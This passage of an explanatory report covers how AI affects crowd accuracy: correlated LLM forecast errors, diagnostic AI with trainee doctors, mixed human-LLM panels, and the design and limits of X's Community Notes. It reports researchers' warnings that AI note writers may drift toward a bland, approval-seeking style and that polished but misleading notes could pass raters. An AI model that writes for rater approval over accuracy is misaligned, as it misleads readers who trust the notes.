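independent advisers. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Spiro gives 1.3 as the figure for three models, but it is the limit for any number of them.

The models made their forecasts in 2025, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Excluding 154 questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. A more serious problem is that unpredictable events produce correlated errors even without shared misconceptions. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance have an error correlation of 1, because they are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 may therefore reflect how hard the questions were. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but these come from research by Mannes and colleagues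 that mostly used numerical estimates, so the figures may not be comparable.

The second study looked for signs that LLMs had influenced the Metaculus crowd. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023, and fitted the equation

change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (LLM forecast − old forecast)

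The outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The β₁ term accounts for the crowd moving towards the truth as news arrived, and β₂ measures any additional movement towards the LLMs' forecast. The crowd tended to move in the LLMs' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but β₂ was only 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance. If the LLMs' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, this would mean about half a point of extra movement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half a point away from the LLMs to one and a half points towards them.

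If the true effect were as large as the one observed, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The follow-up also came only two months after ChatGPT's release, and the LLM forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to an LLM, because their crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. People with less experience might rely on LLMs more.

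In the third study, Spiro compared the biases of people and LLMs in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, their biases were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that LLMs learned existing human biases from their training data, in which case they might reinforce people's mistakes without adding new ones. But five subject areas are too few for firm conclusions, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant.

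Newer models have some of the same limitations. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 LLMs without internet access, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 94 questions resolved after all the models' training data ended, a combination of their forecasts, weighted using earlier questions, was more accurate than any single model. The models' errors differed enough to make combining the forecasts useful. But the models were much less accurate than a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, even when Douven used the market's forecasts from the date each model's training data ended.

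### Trainee doctors with a diagnostic AI

A randomised experiment in a hospital found that AI made groups more accurate and their errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees in China to classify 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. An AI system marked the suspicious area and estimated the probability of cancer. Some trainees had its help while learning from ten example cases, some while making the diagnoses, some at both stages and some at neither.

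The researchers then simulated majority votes by three-person committees drawn from the trainees in each group. They compared the committees' accuracy with the accuracy expected if the three members' errors were independent.

| AI help | Average individual | Majority of three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
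| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during diagnosis raised the majority's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points and individuals' accuracy by 7.7 points. It also reduced the accuracy lost to shared errors from 5.1 to 2.3 points. Committees that had AI help at both stages were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%).

Trainees who had the AI's help only during diagnosis agreed with it on 77% of the scans it classified correctly. On the five scans it got wrong, they gave the right diagnosis about two thirds of the time, so they didn't simply copy it. Without AI, novices may have misread the same difficult scans in the same way, and the AI may have corrected some of those shared mistakes.

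When trainees had AI help only during training, they became more accurate individually, but the loss from shared errors grew to 6.4 points, perhaps because they had learned to look for the same features. Their majority votes still became slightly more accurate. In a second experiment, with 240 different trainees, some had AI help with the first 15 scans and then diagnosed the next 15 without it. On those later scans, they were more accurate and made fewer shared errors than trainees who never had AI help.

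These results may not apply to much larger crowds, because three-person committees can average away little individual error and so lose less when their members share errors. The tool was also a specialised system that showed users which part of the scan to check. An unsupported claim in an AI summary is harder for a reader to check.

### Recording people's judgments before they see the AI's

An organisation can also combine human and AI judgments without showing people the AI's answer first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when their vote could change the result. If each person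 is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure gives the right answer 82.6% of the time.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with showing the AI's advice to one person. They used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false news. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

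| When the person and the AI disagreed | AI as adviser | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received AI advice tended to keep their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Over all cases, separate judgments were 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, because people and the AI often made the same mistake. If those figures stayed the same, separate judgments would be more accurate overall only if the AI were right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, it was right 77% of the time.

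The comparison isn't entirely equal because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of the gain may come from that extra opinion. The procedure also works poorly when people have little ability to judge the question. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51.1% of the time, they did better when they saw the AI's advice with an explanation.

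A forum can partly correct for an AI's influence on numerical estimates if it records people's estimates before they see the AI's. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* warns that an AI's opinion can count too heavily in a crowd's average because each person includes it in their own estimate. Suppose 100 residents initially expect a bridge repair to take 20 weeks on average, and their average rises to 23 after they read an AI estimate of 30. If the errors of the residents and the AI are all independent, the best combined estimate is about 20.1 weeks when the AI is only as accurate as one resident, and 25 weeks when it is as accurate as the residents' initial average.

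The paper's method similarly adjusts the final average towards or away from the initial one. In three laboratory experiments, the adjusted average was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the crowd without AI and the unadjusted average of the crowd with AI.

### Groups of people and LLMs

Adding people to a group of LLMs can make it more accurate even if most of those people are less accurate than the LLMs. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 LLMs to distinguish real news headlines from versions with the social groups swapped, such as men and women. They combined the LLMs' answers with those of people from an earlier experiment. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight when their answers were combined using either a simple average or weights learned separately for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender.

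| Group | Simple average | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen LLMs | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen LLMs | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| LLMs with high general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and high-scoring LLMs | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With weights that varied by topic, the best group of people and LLMs was 6.1 percentage points more accurate than the best group of only people or only LLMs. With a simple average, the best mixed group's advantage was 2.4 points, and mixing people with randomly chosen LLMs was less accurate than using those LLMs alone. None of the simple averages matched the best single LLM, GPT-4o, which was right 72.1% of the time.

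The LLMs tended to be right and wrong on the same headlines. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with a statistic that is 0 when performances are unrelated and 1 at its maximum. It averaged 0.86 among LLMs, 0.39 among people and 0.55 in mixed groups. People therefore contributed different errors, but the group needed suitable weights to benefit fully, and learning those weights required headlines with known answers.

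Mixed groups also did best in a larger study of medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. Physicians could list several possible diagnoses, and each LLM listed five. The combined ranking gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

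Depending on the model, an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. The five-physician groups missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of all cases, and an LLM listed it in 17% to 32% of these. Adding one LLM to five physicians could therefore bring the correct diagnosis onto the list in at most about 7% of all cases. An individual physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and so had more to gain from adding an LLM.

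Diagnosis suits this kind of combination because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ. LLMs agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so adding a physician could help where adding another LLM might not. Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains may be smaller in practice, because the website's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value. The LLMs in both studies are also much older than those available in late 2026, and people may add less to newer models.

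### How to test coherence ranking

The AI in these experiments gave its own answer, whereas a curator chooses which human answers people see. None of the experiments ranked contributions by coherence. Some research on AI advice does not measure the group's accuracy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, compares advice from AI panels of different sizes but scores only individuals.

A direct test of coherence ranking could work like this:

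1. Several hundred people estimate the answers to 200 questions and give a short reason for each estimate. The questions concern events in the near future, so neither readers nor an LLM ranker can know the answers.
2. For each question, the researchers make four selections of ten comments. One is random, and the others favour polish, internal consistency or agreement. All four contain comments of similar length.
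3. New participants make their own estimates, read comments from one randomly assigned selection and then revise their estimates.
4. Half the readers in each group see the same ten comments. The others see different sets of ten, chosen by the same rule from a larger pool.
5. Once the answers are known, the researchers compare the error of each group's average, along with individual errors, shared bias and the error correlation.

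The random selection is necessary because reading any ten comments may change people's estimates. The fourth step separates the effect of the ranking rule from the effect of showing everyone the same comments. Some evidence from AI agents already suggests that this distinction matters. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, giving each agent different evidence avoided herding and led to more substantive revisions than giving all agents the same evidence.

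With 200 questions, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two crowds 80% of the time. The researchers should report separately on questions where only a few commenters were close to the truth, because a ranking rule could improve accuracy on most questions but fail on these.

The case for curation would be stronger if the ranking made both individual readers and the crowd's average more accurate than if it helped individuals but made the average less accurate.

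A forum that has kept old comments with numerical estimates could run a simpler test without recruiting anyone. For each question that now has an answer, it could rank the comments by coherence, average the estimates in the top ten, and compare the result with the averages of many random sets of ten. This would show whether coherent comments give a better combined estimate, but not how reading them changes other people's judgments.

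## Curation that seeks agreement between opposed groups

X's Community Notes already ranks contributions by a form of agreement. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule, called bridging-based ranking, in effect gives more weight to agreement between people who are likely to make different mistakes. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can study which notes the rule selects.

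### How the ranking works

Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough political group could push its own notes through. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

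- μ is a general term for how readily raters call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which measures one person's leniency.
- iₙ is the note term, which measures the note's appeal once everything else is accounted for.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the match between the viewpoints of the rater and the note. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. A penalty discourages large values, and in the original version it was five times as strong for the note term as for viewpoints. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and only appeal that viewpoints don't explain raises the note term. A note appears publicly if its term is at least 0.40, although X has since added further models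 and filters.

Suppose a post claims that the bridge will reopen in June, and two notes correct it. The first reads "Another lie from the council: the bearings alone take sixteen weeks". The second reads "The contractor's schedule allows ten weeks for the deck, then sixteen for the bearings". Eighty critics of the council (viewpoint +1) and twenty supporters (viewpoint −1) rate both notes. The general term is 0.30, the rater terms are zero, and the penalty is left out.

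| | Critics who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 82% | +0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second note | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

The first note wins a plain vote, but only the second passes the threshold of 0.40. In this simplified case, even a thousand more critics who rated the notes the same way would not change the result.

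Readers lose little here, because both notes mention the sixteen weeks. But if the council's supporters distrusted the contractor and rejected the second note too, while every critic accepted it, that note would get the same term as the first and stay hidden. The formula can't distinguish partisan wording from a true claim that one side refuses to believe.

The model also treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that this makes them look like the raters whose approval should matter most, which could help someone use new accounts to promote a note.

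### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging rule by showing misleading posts to Twitter users with or without notes. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so it may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, but that survey included notes that had scored too low to appear publicly. In a test on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

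The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on that subject were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme.

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at about 19,000 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. A public note appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Grok makes mistakes, but these rates suggest that false posts are more likely than accurate ones to get a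 note, although most false posts don't get one.

Notes can also arrive too late. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, report an average wait of 26 hours during the programme's first four years. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, R Street, a think tank, found a median of about six hours for notes that reached a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026. These figures don't show how much the system has sped up, because a few very slow notes can raise an average far above the median. According to research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than a tenth.

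### Correct notes that one side rejects

The low rate for elections is harmful because many of the hidden notes are accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes about misinformation on the 2024 US election never appeared, as Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) report in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*.

Renée DiResta, who researches online rumours, examined one case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had in fact updated the candidates' totals in two groups, a minute apart, and Pratt had received 21,870 votes across the two updates. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts with a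 combined 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none appeared. Nearly all had enough ratings, but the raters disagreed.

Eight of the other notes defended the rumour, and none of those appeared either. A rule that required only one side's approval could have published both the notes correcting the rumour and those defending it. Bridging prevented false notes from appearing but also left the rumour uncorrected.

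People can also disagree in ways that a single left-right axis doesn't capture. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second axis, giving each rater and note another viewpoint number, and the model better predicted ratings it wasn't trained on. They interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes that hardly divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those with the most.

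Adding the second axis to X's model would not be enough to publish these notes, because their note terms would stay low. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement on both axes, which would hide even more notes, or on either one, which would publish more, including some that should stay hidden.

### Raters who anticipate the result

Bridging depends on raters saying what they think, but Community Notes also rewards them for agreeing with a note's final status. In September 2022, it began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched that status, and new contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. This resembles selecting people by past accuracy, except that the score measures agreement with the system's decisions instead of with the truth.

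Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' viewpoints before and after the change and concluded that minority raters had started to conform. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint match and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Other explanations are possible, because the programme was changing quickly and began showing notes to the general public in November 2022. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating may also mean people had become fairer. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) credits the bridging algorithm with making moderation less polarised.

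Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's. It would remove the reward for conforming, but it could also give more weight to raters who are consistently wrong.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them. Miller and colleagues set out the rules. The operator of an AI writer first submits 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and another AI model predicts whether raters would find the notes relevant and free of opinion. After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends mainly on its

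hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

The hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Satisfying raters on both sides therefore lets a writer submit more notes, and accuracy helps only as far as raters recognise it.

Within a year, AI was writing a large share of the notes. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of daily notes, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator. In June, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself. The number of notes by people stayed fairly stable up to March, so AI writers seem to have added notes instead of replacing human ones. In June, 42% of posts with a public note had received proposals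 only from AI, and 30% only from people.

The Community Writer uses AI to select posts and drafts before any rater sees them. In June 2026, it received about 683,000 posts through its largest feed. One model discarded 83% of them as unlikely to get a public note. The system then drafted notes on about 77,000 posts and, after further filtering, submitted notes on about 9,000. Raters approved notes on 946 posts. The system can also withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail.

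The Community Writer saves volunteers a lot of time. It produced more than half of all public notes while using only 22% of ratings. But its filters predict whether raters will agree, so they may discard a correct note on a divisive subject before most raters consider it.

Raters tend to favor AI notes over human ones. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes, but AI writers may choose easier posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters also described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced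 more often.

Li and Bakker also compared scores from people who had rated every note on the same post. The AI notes still scored higher for helpfulness, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Neither comparison measured whether the notes were true.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes, had already warned that AI notes may converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style that passes the bridging test, and that polished but misleading notes could pass if raters can't tell persuasive from accurate writing. They suggest rewarding AI writers for new styles and lines of research, and having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters judge it.

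The warning applies to the Community Writer, because X trained one of its two writing models on what people had found helpful. AI notes could also share errors. DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate note writing. If their models misread a kind of evidence, they could repeat the mistake in thousands of proposed notes, and human raters would have to catch it.

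X's newer Collaborative Notes show both the risk and a partial remedy. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted these notes and contributors have refined them, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. During the Los Angeles rumour, the tool at first confirmed that the screenshot showing zero votes for Pratt was real, without checking why the count was zero. Later versions of the note were accurate.

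### An AI that argues back

AI can also introduce disagreement while people are still writing. Mohammadi and Yasseri asked 893 Americans to write notes on political posts. The writers then revised their notes after GPT-4 generated a response to each one that opposed, supported or merely restated it. Another 1,354 people, who identified as Democrats or Republicans, rated the original and revised notes.

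Writers used counterarguments less than other feedback. But raters from both parties were more likely to see improvement in revised notes that drew more on the feedback, and this link was strongest for counterarguments. The advantage of counterarguments over supportive feedback was negligible among Democratic raters and larger among Republican ones.

The experiment assigned the type of feedback at random, but the writers decided how much of it to use, and more careful writers may have used more. Mohammadi and Yasseri also measured use by how closely the revised note resembled GPT-4's text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's prose rather than its objections. They measured helpfulness, not accuracy, so a design like this still needs to be tested on claims with known answers.

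### Collecting judgments before showing any

A platform can protect independence by asking people for their own judgment before they see anyone else's. The original Community Notes did this in part by counting only the first five ratings of a note when it scored raters. People made those ratings before the note had a status they could copy. But raters could still guess the outcome, and Li and Bakker point out that someone who reads several notes on a post may learn from one before rating the next.

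Berger and colleagues' comparison of separate judgments with AI advice supports a stricter version that collects people's judgments separately. Its main drawback is that a false post keeps spreading without a correction while the platform waits for enough judgments. People also lose the chance to learn from each other, and such learning helped the decentralised groups that Becker and colleagues studied.

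After people answer, the platform can show the distribution of their answers. For the Pratt rumour, X could have displayed a correction and noted that raters were split along political lines. Readers would at least have seen the link to the county's results. But the same rule might have required X to display notes defending the rumour, and some readers would have believed them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

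In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to recover the correct answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose a town asks its residents whether the bridge will reopen by August. It won't, because the bearings can't go in until the deck is finished, but few people know this.

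| | Share of residents | Average prediction of how many will say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 65% | 15% |
| Say "no" | 35% | 24% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18% |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer. But 35% said "no" when people expected only about 18% to, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

The method works because people are unsure which situation they are in. Suppose residents know that 35% would say "no" if the bridge were going to stay closed, and 10% if it were going to reopen. Anyone who is unsure will predict a share between 10% and 35%. If the bridge stays closed, the actual 35% is higher than the average prediction. If it reopens, the actual 10% is lower. Either way, the correct answer gets more votes than people expect.

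Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Unlike weighting by past accuracy, it needs no track record, so it could help a newcomer who has noticed a flaw.

The method needs people to reason well from shared background knowledge and to report their predictions honestly. Suppose 10% of residents believe a false rumour that the council has secretly sold the bridge. Those residents predict that 10% of people believe it, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 5.5%, below the actual 10%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method classifies it as true. An organised group could also cheat by predicting very little support for its own answer. A forum could more safely use the method to decide which minority claims an expert should review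 than to decide which claims to display as true.

### Reserving space for low-ranked contributions

A ranking system can give underrated comments a chance by reserving some places for low-ranked contributions chosen at random. Sandeep Pandey and colleagues reported in 2005 that, in simulations, a modest amount of randomness improved search results over time because it let users discover good new pages, but too much made the results worse.

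On Community Notes, this could help notes that lack ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for public display. It would not have helped the corrections about Pratt, which had plenty of ratings.

Random exposure also spreads bad information. Suppose 2% of a forum's low-ranked comments contain a correct and important point that nobody else has made, while 30% contain a false claim. If 1,000 readers each see one of these comments at random, about 20 will see a valuable one and about 300 will see a false claim, which some of them will believe.

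The forum can reduce this harm by showing the random comments only to volunteer raters who know that nobody has checked them. If each comment needs ten ratings and the raters always recognise a valuable one, finding each valuable comment takes about 500 ratings. Community Notes already uses a similar number, which R Street estimates at 304 for each AI note that appears and 908 for each human one. In practice the forum would need more than 500, because raters would miss some valuable comments, especially those that contradict what most raters believe.
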